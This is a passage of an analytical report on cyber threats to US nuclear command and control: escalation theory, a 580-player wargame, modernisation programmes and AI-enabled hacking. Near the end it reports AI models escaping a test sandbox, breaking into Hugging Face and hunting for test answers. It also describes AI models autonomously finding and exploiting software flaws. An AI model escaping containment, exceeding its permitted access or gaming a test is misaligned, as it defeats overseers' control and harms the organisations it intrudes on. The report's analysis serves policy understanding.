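By the same rule, higher costs make deals easier to find, and a nuclear war would cost far more than 10, which seems to count against the argument. But a hidden hack could also convince the attacker that it would escape most of the damage. Suppose a nuclear clash would normally cost each side 60, and the attacker believes that its hack cuts its own cost to 10. It still wants at least 50. The defender would give up as much as 70 to avoid such a war, so a deal is possible. However, the defender thinks the attacker would get only 0.1 × 100 − 60 = −50 from fighting,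 so it treats the demand as a bluff and offers nothing.

This second version is closer to the crisis that worries Gartzke and Lindsay, in which each side raises the risk of war, hoping the other will back down. The attacker knows that it does not have to back down. The defender also stands firm, taking risks that it would not take if it knew the state of its own network.

### If the defender notices

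Much depends on whether the defender discovers the intrusion and can repair the damage in time. The defender may also believe it has found an intruder when there is none. Gartzke and Lindsay set out the possibilities roughly as follows:

| What the defender believes | There is an intruder | There is no intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | Risk of war rises | Deterrence holds |
| An intruder has got in and the damage remains | Attacker can demand concessions, or defender may launch early | Attacker can bluff, or defender may launch early |
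| An intruder got in but the damage is repaired | Distrust grows | Distrust grows |

Most earlier writing assumed that a government which found its command network failing would feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost them. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen, but they point out that the government would also learn it is weaker than it thought, which may persuade it to compromise. They worry more about intrusions that the government doesn't notice.

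The danger also varies between pairs of states, and is greatest when a state skilled at hacking faces a weaker nuclear power. The main example is the United States and North Korea. The United States is more likely to get into North Korea's network unnoticed, and North Korea's small arsenal makes it more tempting to try to disarm the country completely. Against Russia, which has a large arsenal and better network defences, the same attempt would look much riskier.

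In a later paper, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Lindsay listed 21 ways hacking could contribute to nuclear escalation and rated only four as clearly plausible. He considered the commitment problem the most dangerous because it does not require anyone to panic or make a mistake. He also stressed that all 21 were very unlikely and that the operations would be extremely difficult.

### Spying and shared systems

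James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is more concerned with wars that turn nuclear without either side planning it. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), he argues that fear of hacking could create pressure to use nuclear weapons early, regardless of how well the hacking would actually work. He describes ways a government might wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under attack.

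One reason is that a government could mistake spying for an attack. A spy and a saboteur need the same access to a network and use many of the same methods to get it, and a spy can often add destructive code later. Lindsay notes that Stuxnet began by mapping the Iranian plant's network. An intruder in a nuclear command and control network might only want to check that the other side's forces were under firm control, which could even be reassuring. The government that found him would have no easy way to know this, and during a crisis it might have only hours to decide what he was there for.

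*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, a 2020 article in the Texas National Security Review, examined whether this could happen between the United States and China. It compared the views of the two countries' leaders and the way their forces organise and run cyber operations, and concluded that the risk of unintended escalation "cannot be dismissed". This cautious finding rests on what leaders and armed forces say and do in peacetime, since no such crisis has tested it.

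Acton's other mechanism involves systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, an overlap he calls entanglement. American satellites that carry communications for both are one example. Suppose that during a conventional war with the United States, Chinese hackers disable one of these satellites to disrupt American ships and aircraft. The attack also cuts a link to American nuclear forces, and American leaders have to guess whether that was its purpose.

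In *Escalation through Entanglement*, an earlier article in International Security, Acton distinguishes two ways this could lead to nuclear use. The first is "misinterpreted warning", in which the victim mistakes a conventional operation for preparation for a nuclear attack. The second is the "damage-limitation window", in which the victim may not expect an immediate nuclear attack but fears that it will soon be unable to find and destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons if it needs to. It may then want to act while its systems still work. American attacks on Chinese or Russian systems could have the same effects.

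The spying mechanism requires only a successful intrusion and a frightened government. Entanglement requires a war between nuclear powers, but both sides in such a war would have good military reasons to attack the shared systems. Entanglement is therefore the easier of Acton's two mechanisms to imagine, although he does not say how likely such a war is.

Separating nuclear systems from conventional ones would reduce this danger but could create another. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) argues that attackers can be more certain what they are hitting when a network carries only nuclear traffic. If that network also depends on a few central hubs, they may be confident enough to plan a first strike around disabling those hubs. The design she rates as most resilient to hacking is a nuclear-only network spread over many small parts with many routes between them, but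 this structure also makes it the most expensive and least efficient. If a network with the same structure also serves conventional forces, she expects its complexity to create the highest chance of accidental nuclear use.

### North Korea's missile tests

The closest thing to a real case is the reported American sabotage of North Korean missile tests. In March 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had decided in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on the missile programme, and that many missiles had then begun to explode or veer off course. American planners call this approach "left of launch", meaning it stops a missile before it takes off.

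The evidence for sabotage is circumstantial. Countries usually have many failures when they start building rockets and fewer as their engineers gain experience. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea's missile program shaken* points out that North Korea's missiles were reliable from the 1980s into the 2000s and then began to fail more often. Many of the failures involved the intermediate-range Musudan. The Washington Times (2017), citing a United Nations report, counted six Musudan failures in 2016.

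There are good reasons to doubt that hackers caused North Korea's missile failures. Task & Purpose's *Is The Pentagon Really Sabotaging North Korea's Missile Tests With Cyber Attacks?* cites a database in which 51 of the 66 missiles that North Korea launched from 2014 onwards succeeded. Even if hackers had caused every failure, they would have stopped fewer than one missile in four. The New York Times itself acknowledged, in a passage that the Nautilus Institute's *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests?* (2017) reproduces, that North Korea was trying new designs and new engines, which often fail without sabotage. The overall success rate does not rule out sabotage of the Musudan, but the Musudan was also one of the new designs. When a television interviewer asked President Trump in 2017 about American involvement, he said he would "rather not discuss it", according to Task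 & Purpose.

Chatham House's *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* (2019) concluded that it was unclear whether the attacks had worked or were mainly a bluff, but that this hardly mattered, because belief in them was enough to make North Korea less confident that it could launch its missiles. On this view, the case supports Acton's argument better than Gartzke and Lindsay's. The commitment problem arises only when the defender suspects nothing, and North Korea's leaders could have learned of the sabotage from an American newspaper.

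It is harder to say what they did with that suspicion. Schneider thinks a small nuclear power like North Korea would need only "a small nudge" about the weakness of its command system to strike first. She cites a 2022 North Korean law that allows a nuclear first strike if a fatal attack on important strategic targets seems imminent. The law fits her argument but doesn't show that hacking had any influence, because North Korea has also long had reason to fear American bombs and missiles. Lindsay suggests that a state that discovers sabotage might instead check its systems, repair them and enter the next crisis more confident than before.

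### What fear of disconnection leads to

A government that expects to lose contact with its nuclear forces has three obvious ways to respond. It can launch early, while its orders still get through. It can pre-delegate, authorizing commanders in advance to fire under stated conditions without an order from the capital. Or it can automate part of the launch process, so that retaliation doesn't depend on the capital or the commanders.

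These concerns predate computer hacking. In 1987 Ashton Carter, later the American secretary of defense, warned that the superpowers' command systems could "come to fear their vulnerability so much" that they would seriously consider striking first (quoted in Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023).

Pre-delegation and automation can relieve that pressure. If submarine crews are allowed to fire without a message from the capital, the government has less to lose by waiting, and an enemy has less to gain by cutting the link. But both measures strengthen the "always" part of the always/never requirement at the expense of "never", because more people or machines can start a launch.

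It is less certain that fear would lead to an early launch. A leader who doubts that orders will reach the missiles must also doubt that a first strike would succeed. He can try to repair the communication links, or rely on submarines that can launch later. Lindsay notes that warning systems have produced hundreds, possibly thousands, of false alarms and that none has led to a launch, although he asks whether this was due to luck or good organisation.

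### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that any government would stake a first strike on a hack. A government can test a missile many times on a range, but it cannot rehearse a cyberattack on the enemy's real command network without revealing it. Each operation also needs custom-built software and detailed intelligence about the target network. Stuxnet took years to prepare, and its target was an enrichment plant, which should be easier to attack than the command and control systems of a working nuclear force.

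Even a successful hack might stop working once a war begins, because the enemy switches to reserve systems and bombs destroy some of the equipment that the hackers had studied. An attacker who wrongly relies on the hack could lose several cities. Lindsay therefore expects that any state that breaks into an enemy's NC3 will want other weapons in case the hack fails, and that hacking will matter mainly in combination with them.

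Research on ordinary cyberattacks also supports the sceptics. Schneider's 2026 review covers databases of past incidents, studies of hacking during conventional wars, wargames, and surveys on how people would respond to a cyberattack. This work generally finds that cyber operations do not make crises more violent and may sometimes help calm them. One possible reason is that a cyberattack does not provoke the same emotions as a bombing.

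However, very little of this evidence concerns attacks on nuclear command, and most of it comes from situations where nobody expected a major war. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that hacking may relieve tension in peacetime, but that in an acute crisis, when leaders already think war is likely, they may be tempted to use it early because it works best as a surprise.

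The sceptics' case is also an argument about what a well-informed attacker would do. Leaders who overestimate their hackers might take the gamble anyway.

### A wargame with 580 players

Schneider and two colleagues tested how people behave with such a weapon by running a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded and began moving its nuclear forces.

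The researchers randomly gave each team one of four starting positions. Some teams could hack the neighbour's NC3, some learned that the neighbour could hack theirs, some had both and some had neither. The briefing described either hack as very likely to block nuclear launches, but for an unknown length of time.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, and all of them had the hack:

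| Starting position | Teams using nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|
| Could hack the neighbour, own system safe | 21% |
| Could hack the neighbour, own system vulnerable | 11% |
| Own system vulnerable, no hack | 0% |
| Neither | 0% |

The teams that were only vulnerable were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario, which suggests that fear of being cut off does not lead straight to early launch. Among their players, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some explained that they were no longer sure their own weapons would work.

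The teams with a hack were eager to use it. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of those with a safe system used it, as did 92 per cent of those whose own system was vulnerable. Many players thought hacking was less provocative than an air strike because it was covert. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without a hack included one in their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams whose written plans described a campaign against the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 planned to hack its NC3, and 19 of those combined the hack with attacks by other means, such as air strikes.

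These results support part of Gartzke and Lindsay's argument, since secret access made teams bolder. They do not test the other part, that a neighbour unaware of the hack would stand firm, because no team played the neighbour. The results also weaken the sceptics' claim that uncertainty would hold attackers back. The briefing described both hacks in almost the same cautious wording, yet players tended to trust their own and play down the enemy's.

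The 21 per cent figure represents about five teams, because the 115 teams were divided among four positions and some played only the first scenario. Only 16 per cent of players reported nuclear expertise, and a three-hour game cannot reproduce the fear of a real war. The researchers also made the hack far more powerful than they thought likely, so that finding no effect would be stronger evidence. The game is therefore better evidence of how people think when they believe they have such a weapon than of how often a real crisis would turn nuclear.

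The researchers were concerned that many teams responded to vulnerability by turning to pre-delegation or automation to protect their ability to retaliate. One team planned to issue "dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, which meant that a hack that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war. The team planned to tell the neighbour about this authority.

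## Does the cyber threat justify replacing old systems with digital ones?

A government that fears losing contact with its nuclear forces can build a network that is harder to cut, which is less drastic than launching early, pre-delegating launch authority or automating. The United States is replacing many parts of its NC3, and officials often mention hackers when they ask Congress for the money. But their own statements suggest that hacking is a secondary reason for buying new equipment, though it is a stronger reason to take care over how that equipment works.

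### The official case

The Nuclear Posture Reviews of 2010, 2018 and 2022 all stressed the need to modernise NC3, according to the Congressional Research Service. Herbert Lin, a Stanford University specialist in cyber policy, describes the 2018 review's reasons in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*. The United States had last modernised the system on a large scale in the mid-1980s, and its satellites had since become much more vulnerable to attack. Rivals were also putting more emphasis on limited nuclear strikes, so American commanders needed communication links that would keep working in a region where nuclear weapons had already exploded.

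The 2018 review treated cyberattack as a separate and mostly future problem. It judged that the existing system still worked well but called for further steps to defend networks, authenticate messages and keep data intact. The 2022 review listed cyber threats alongside threats from space and electromagnetic pulse.

Air Force leaders repeated much of this in 2026. General Davis, who commands the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, told a Senate subcommittee that the president relies on NC3 systems "built on Cold War-era architecture" (Davis 2026, *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*). He promised to make security part of each system from the design stage, "and not as an afterthought".

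Two days later, Gebara (2026), in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, told a House subcommittee that the Air Force was adding cybersecurity programmes "to protect new digital infrastructure from adversary threats". In that sentence, hacking is a danger that comes with the new equipment, not the reason for buying it.

### How much of the case rests on hacking

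Even if nobody could hack its nuclear command and control systems, the United States would still have to replace almost everything on the public list.

Even without a cyber threat, the military would have to replace its airborne command posts because of their age. The Air Force has only four E-4Bs, all converted Boeing 747s, and Davis reports that it has looked for spare parts in a retired NASA 747. The Navy's E-6B is a modified Boeing 707 that it first received in 1989.

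Age matters less for the current infrared warning satellites, which the Air Force began launching in 2011. They are few, expensive and easy to find, so an enemy could blind the United States by destroying a handful. The Space Force, which now operates them, plans to spread the work among many smaller satellites in lower orbits. These should also track new kinds of missile better, including hypersonic weapons that manoeuvre in flight. Davis mentions China's DF-5C missile, which may be able to go partway round the Earth in orbit and attack from an unexpected direction.

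For other supporters of modernisation, the main concern is decapitation. In *Report Release Webinar* (2026), Mahnken, Edelman and colleagues from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, and other institutions discussed the case for new NC3. The event's summary cites cooperation between Russia and China and "a growing threat of nuclear decapitation". Hackers could contribute to such an attack, but missiles alone could also carry it out.

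Lin cites the March 2019 Senate testimony of General Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, as an example of the view that the cyber threat to the existing system was "fairly minimal". Lin also cites Hyten's warning in that testimony that the system might not work properly in about ten years. Hyten therefore wanted the system replaced even though he thought hackers posed little danger to it.

Public testimony may understate the cyber threat, since officials have good reason not to describe weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Hacking could carry more weight in classified assessments. But on the public evidence, ageing equipment and threats to satellites would justify most of the programme, and the cyber threat adds little to the argument for starting it.

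### What the money buys

In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that sustaining and modernising NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $15 billion a year on average. That includes keeping old equipment running until the new equipment arrives. The Congressional Research Service lists some of the larger requests for fiscal 2026: $1.8 billion to replace the E-4B, $1.3 billion for new communications satellites and $1.2 billion for aircraft that relay orders to submarines. For missile warning and tracking from space, the Pentagon asked for $3.5 billion and counted on another $9.4 billion from a separate spending law. None of these figures lists cyber security spending separately.

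Warning satellites take the largest share of those requests. Four Next-Gen OPIR satellites will replace the six now in orbit, according to Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025). C4ISRNET's *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) reports that two will watch from high above the equator, at an expected cost of $9.5 billion, and two will cover the polar regions for $5.9 billion. Officials regard them as an interim step toward the constellations in lower orbits. GAO's *Can DOD's Ambitious New Missile Threat Tracking System Deliver* puts the cost of the low-orbit constellation at $35 billion through fiscal 2029. Each satellite in that constellation will need replacing after about five years.

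In 2025, the Pentagon finished replacing its 1980s Milstar communications satellites with a newer type called AEHF. It is already paying for AEHF's successor. Boeing won a $2.8 billion contract for the first two of the new satellites, according to Defense Daily's *Space Systems Command Gives Nod to Boeing Over Northrop Grumman*.

The land-based missile force will get new command equipment too. Sentinel, the replacement for Minuteman III, includes new launch control centres as well as a new missile, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) follows its progress. The main programmes stood as follows at the latest public report:

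| Programme | What it replaces or adds | Latest public status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-4C | E-4B airborne command posts | Testing began in August 2025 and will take several years | Gebara |
| E-130J | The E-6B's radio relay to submarines | In development; the Navy is upgrading the E-6B to last until fiscal 2038 | Congressional Research Service |
| Looking Glass-Next | The E-6B's role as an airborne command post | Early planning in April 2026, after the Air Force took over the job from the Navy | Gebara |
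| Evolved Strategic SATCOM | AEHF communications satellites | Boeing has the contract for the first two | Defense Daily |
| Next-Gen OPIR | Infrared warning satellites | By June 2025 the first launch had slipped to 2026; polar launch due in 2028 | C4ISRNET |
| Low-orbit tracking satellites | A new layer of missile tracking | First launches of operational satellites in September 2025 | GAO |
| Sentinel | Minuteman III missiles and their launch control centres | Air Force aims to restart full development in December 2026 and field it in the early 2030s | GAO |

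Several of these dates may slip. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) urged the agency in charge of the low-orbit constellation to be more realistic and open about the risks to delivery. Delay also creates a security risk, because the old and new systems have to run side by side for longer and defenders have to protect both.

### Sentinel's unfinished software

Sentinel is a good test of the promise to build security in from the start. GAO reported in July 2026 that programmers had written only about 18 per cent of its software. Officials said the amount had hardly changed since late 2024 because the team had gone back to work out what the software needed to do. They rated software as a high risk, partly because more code than planned may need nuclear certification, the official check that equipment is fit for use with nuclear weapons.

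The programme also had no approved cybersecurity strategy. It plans to update its strategy when it seeks approval to return to full development. A conventional hypersonic missile in the same GAO assessment had a strategy that was approved in April 2024.

This looks bad beside Davis's promise, but Sentinel is being restructured after its costs rose sharply, so many of its plans are awaiting approval. Most of the code also does not exist yet, so its designers can still build protections into it. Officials told GAO that they were working on requirements such as "zero trust", an approach in which each part of a network checks every user and device, including those already inside. A separate GAO review in 2026 found that the Air Force and its contractor had still not settled the software design or how to measure progress on it, so nobody can yet judge how secure the result will be.

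GAO's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2017) found that the Air Force understood the short-term needs of its 62 NC3 component systems but lacked the staff and money to plan for the long term. Four of the eight purchasing programmes that GAO reviewed had schedules so tight that any problem could delay them. In 2018 the Pentagon made the head of Strategic Command the single operational commander for NC3, but the work remains spread out. Gebara counts more than 150 systems in American NC3, and the Air Force and Space Force manage about three-quarters of them.

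### Why old equipment can be safer, and why that does not last

The best-known example of old NC3 equipment is the missile force's eight-inch floppy disks. The Strategic Automated Command and Control System, a network that helps carry orders to nuclear forces, used them with 1970s IBM computers until 2019, when the Air Force switched to solid-state digital storage.

The old system had security advantages. Its network had no internet connection, few hackers had ever seen a computer of that kind, and tampering with a disk would have required physical access or an accomplice. But spare parts were hard to find, and fewer technicians each year knew how to make repairs. A system that breaks down when it is needed fails the "always" half of the always/never requirement as much as one disabled by a hacker.

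The disks offered little protection. Early computer viruses spread on floppy disks, much as the infection that reached the Pentagon's classified networks in 2008 arrived on a flash drive. The isolation of the network mattered far more than the age of the disks. Lin attributes the low exposure of NC3 in general to dedicated wiring between fixed points, and notes that engineers have plugged many newer components into the same wiring without losing that benefit. The Air Force could therefore give up floppy disks with little loss of security, but replacing the wiring with a shared network would be a much bigger change.

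Obscurity is a weaker defence than isolation. It may stop a casual hacker, but Russia or China can buy the same obsolete computers, or recruit someone who used to maintain them, and spend years looking for flaws. The original designers worried about nuclear blast, broken parts and disloyal crews. Many worked before the World Wide Web existed, so they had little reason to include ways of detecting a remote intruder, and an old machine might keep no record of a break-in.

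Modern equipment is easier to monitor and repair, because software can check a digital network for unusual traffic and engineers can fix a flaw once they find it. Davis says his command is using machine learning to detect intrusions.

But patching is also risky, because hackers can hide malicious code in a trusted supplier's update, as they did in the SolarWinds attack. Updates to nuclear systems may also be slow, since engineers can't change certified code without checking that it still meets the standard. A flaw that a company would fix within days could remain unfixed for much longer in a launch control centre.

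The new satellites show how protection against one threat can increase exposure to another. An enemy with a few anti-satellite missiles could not destroy a constellation of hundreds. However, the satellites in each generation are likely to share software and ground stations, so one flaw could affect many of them at once, which is called a common-mode failure. The Viasat attackers exploited a similar weakness, reaching many modems through one management network. Replacing the satellites every five years lets engineers remove old flaws but could also introduce new ones.

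### Lin's argument about new functions

Lin accepts that the United States has to modernise NC3 but objects to how much the Pentagon wants the new system to do. His argument starts with the 2018 review, which called for commanders to share information across their networks and to plan nuclear and conventional operations together. In 2020 General Hyten said that NC3 would operate partly within Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and weapons from all the armed services in one network.

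Each added function makes software more complex, other things being equal. Better programming tools can offset this for a while, but users then ask for more functions. Complex software has more places where flaws can occur and is harder to test. Lin expects this complexity to increase the cyber risk at least as much as the new outside connections will. He notes that the F-35, a fighter that can also carry nuclear bombs, needs at least 8 million lines of code.

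The connections will also change. In 2014 Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of Strategic Command, said the United States was moving from dedicated wires to a "networked IP-based" system. IP is the set of addressing rules the internet uses. A military network can use it without connecting to the internet, but attackers know the technology well.

A group of 150 systems contains 150 × 149 ÷ 2 = 11,175 possible pairs. With dedicated wiring, only the pairs that someone has deliberately joined can exchange data, while on a shared network every pair can do so unless something blocks it. Defenders of a shared network therefore have to keep thousands of unwanted connections closed instead of guarding a limited number of wires.

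Lin also doubts that security will take priority when it conflicts with other goals. Users want speed and convenience, and often switch off protections that get in the way. The armed services buy most of the equipment, and most of their work is conventional, so they may favour features that help conventional forces even if nuclear command becomes less secure. He therefore wants Strategic Command to control more of the money. In the defence act for fiscal 2024, Congress created a single budget category for NC3 and required a yearly assessment of its funding. This should make neglect easier to see, though it does not necessarily give Strategic Command the final say.

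New systems are also at a disadvantage because nobody has yet found their worst faults. Operators have spent decades finding and fixing problems in the present NC3, and Lin points out that a new system would need decades of use to build up the same experience.

He proposes first deciding what a president and the nuclear forces cannot do without, then building a simple system that provides only that. The system might not, for example, let bomber crews report damage or receive new targets in flight. Designers could add other functions later, or keep the simple system as a separate backup. He would also run old and new equipment in parallel for a long time and compare their outputs. The missile force may be able to do this, since GAO expects the Air Force could need to keep testing Minuteman III for another two decades.

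### The modernisers' reply

Supporters of the programme have a good argument against simply keeping the old equipment, which is no use once its machines cannot be repaired, even if its wiring cannot be hacked. Gebara told Congress that the choice was now between prompt modernisation and "capability shortfalls".

They also have reasons for linking nuclear and conventional networks. If an enemy used one or two nuclear weapons against American forces in Asia or Europe, commanders there would have to keep fighting a conventional war while the president considered a nuclear reply. If their networks were separate, neither might know what the other was doing. Sharing equipment also saves money. Lin himself acknowledges that the satellites that warn of an attack on the United States can detect the shorter-range missiles used in regional wars.

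GAO found in 2017 that most NC3 systems already supported both nuclear and conventional missions, so such sharing isn't new. But this doesn't answer Lin's objection to the new architecture, because two missions can share a satellite without putting all their computers on a common network.

A better reply is that good design can limit the danger. Zero-trust checks can block most of those 11,175 possible connections, and a network with many routes may survive the loss of any one of them. Davis says his command is developing a digital network that does not depend on satellites, which would provide another path for orders. A new design could also better organize what Lin calls "a patchwork of components".

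The strength of this reply depends on details that the Pentagon does not publish. Lin's case rests mainly on experience with other software and on a long history of officials ignoring security reports. He had no measurements from the new NC3, most of which did not exist when he wrote in 2021, and he allows that its managers may already be making the trade-offs he recommends. Still, that experience is extensive, and the modernisers have not yet shown publicly which functions they have given up for security. They have made a convincing case for replacing the old systems, but their case for connecting the new equipment so widely is weaker because it depends on protections that are still unfinished.

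### What Congress requires

In the defence act for fiscal 2018, Congress required the Pentagon to assess every year how well NC3 could withstand a cyberattack. The requirement is in Section 499 of Title 10 of the US Code.

Three years later, Congress ordered the Pentagon to plan how to fix the problems found in the assessment. The plan had to explain how the military would defend NC3 against hackers and who would check that the repairs took place. Lin speculates that the first assessment's results may have worried Congress. That would explain why legislators wanted more than another assessment.

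Section 1512 of the defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to develop and carry out a "threat-driven cyber defense construct", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The phrase implies that planners should start from what particular enemies can do and how they would attack, then decide which defences matter most. The more familiar method is to work through a standard list of precautions, but a network can meet every item and still be open to an attacker who has studied it closely.

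These laws press the Pentagon to find weaknesses but leave much to its judgement. The military can still use a new system after an annual assessment finds it vulnerable. The assessment's value also depends heavily on whether testers are allowed to act like a determined enemy. Lin once watched an army exercise in which the team playing the enemy was supposed to be free to improvise, but learned that its hacking had been tightly restricted. The public cannot tell whether NC3 tests have similar limits.

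### Whether digital systems lead to automation

The main programmes do not require the United States to go beyond the first two levels of automation, which are fixed-rule processing of sensor data and automated cyber defence. New aircraft, radios and satellites can serve a system in which people judge every warning and choose every response. Davis endorsed machine learning for network defence but also pledged that "a human is always in control". The purchases are therefore compatible with either a cautious or an ambitious policy on AI.

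Digital replacements make the later levels of automation easier to reach. Older warning and planning systems often hold their data in separate machines and formats, so adding AI would mean rebuilding much of the equipment. Once the data flows through a common digital network, a future government could add AI as a software update. That decision might attract much less attention than buying a new weapon.

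The amount of data will also create pressure to automate. Hundreds of tracking satellites will produce far more observations than a few large ones, and officers will need computers to sort them. Fixed rules may be enough to combine a missile's tracks, as they have been for decades. If not, operators may turn to machine learning, first to remove clutter and then to estimate whether an attack is under way.

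Planning software could develop in a similar direction. Davis describes an upgrade called the Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System, which will combine several older planning systems into one tool that staff can use together in real time. His description does not include AI recommendations, but a tool that already holds the plans, force data and latest information would be a natural place to add them.

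Lin would accept more automation only if people could still do the essential work themselves. In his example, computers can plan where bombers will refuel in flight faster than people can, but staff who know how to do it by hand can notice an implausible answer and take over if hackers disable the software. Designers have to provide for this from the beginning, with manual controls and information in a form people can use. Lin notes that both civilian and military engineers have sometimes failed to do so.

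## What does AI change in attacking and defending these networks?

The most modest case for automating NC3 concerns only the networks. Attackers who use AI may move through a network faster than people can react, so defenders would need software that finds and stops intruders without waiting for an operator. This is level 2, automated cyber defence, and it leaves warnings and launch decisions to people. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, makes a similar argument in the Lexington Institute's *7.24 Katherine Sutton Transcript* (2026). She says that AI in an adversary's hands "directly threatens our weapons systems", and she calls for automation as part of the response.

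### How well AI can hack

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave the model to organisations that could use it to repair their own software first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) puts the number of these organisations at more than 40.

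Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and an attacker needs both. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, concluded that the AI model Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting flaws. Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one score and estimated that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a margin of error from three to thirteen months.

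Epoch was less sure about the gain in finding flaws. In May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 262 per cent above their 2025 baseline. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so they may have found more just because they searched more. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

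In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether AI models could carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It failed on a second simulation that included industrial control equipment, but Epoch reports that the stronger version given to Glasswing participants later completed that simulation, also in three of ten attempts.

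Keeping such a model private gives defenders only a few months, which is very little time for a nuclear programme that has to certify its software before using it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones in hacking by six to seven months, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten in 2025. The institute cautions that this does not predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made. Once they do, users will be able to remove the safeguards, and no company will be able to withdraw the copies.

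### What carries over to an isolated network

The public test closest to NC3 was an exercise that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies on classified American systems. An unnamed official said that Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws in those systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner went further and told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that he attributed this claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command.

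Unlike Warner, the official did not say that the model had exploited anything in those hours, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) stresses. Warner was speaking secondhand and the official anonymously, so neither account is strong evidence of a break-in. Neither named the systems or mentioned nuclear ones. The testers were also there by invitation, whereas a foreign attacker would first have to get in.

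AI helps attackers least with getting into a network. The AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview access to the simulated network at the start, and the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access. An attacker abroad could not use a model to steer an intrusion inside the isolated parts of NC3. Malicious code carried in on a maintenance laptop would have to act alone, on machines that probably lack the computing power to run a large model.

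AI can do more for the attacker before the intrusion. Someone who has stolen or bought a copy of a component's software could have a model search it for flaws and build an exploit, so obscurity would protect old or unusual equipment less. AI can also help an attacker recruit or plant an insider. North Korea has used it to create convincing false identities and get its people hired by Western firms, according to *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy* (Sutton, 2026). Military security clearance should be harder to pass than a company's hiring process, but contractors and their suppliers employ many of the people who build NC3 parts.

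AI also makes slow repairs more dangerous. A published software fix reveals the flaw it corrects. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Any part of NC3 that includes commercial software faces the same risk for as long as certification delays the update.

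AI probably reduces the work of preparing an attack on NC3 without making the attack itself much faster. That matters because the case for automatic defence rests on speed. The case is strongest for the connected networks around NC3, such as those of suppliers and bases, and for newer digital links if the Pentagon connects them to a wider network. It is weakest for the isolated wiring that still carries many of the orders.

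### A machine-speed intrusion

An intrusion in July 2026 suggests what defenders of connected networks may face. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took more than 17,000 actions. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that the company's own AI detected the intrusion and that other AI agents then analysed it. The intruders were OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test and were looking for its answers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

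Hugging Face shut the models out after two days. Spread evenly over that time, 17,000 actions would be one every ten seconds. No team of people could judge each action at that rate, so the case supports using machines to detect and analyse intrusions. It gives less support to letting machines choose the response, since neither article reports that software made the decision to shut the models out. The models had started inside a sandbox, a software enclosure meant to keep them off the internet. Their escape shows that isolation enforced only by software can fail, but they did not cross a physical gap.

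### How machines defend a network

The American military is already moving toward using AI to defend its networks. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, told senators that Cyber Command was investing in AI to improve "threat detection, response times, and predictive analysis" on military networks. General Davis has said the same of his own command. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, but cite NC3 cybersecurity as one area where progress continues.

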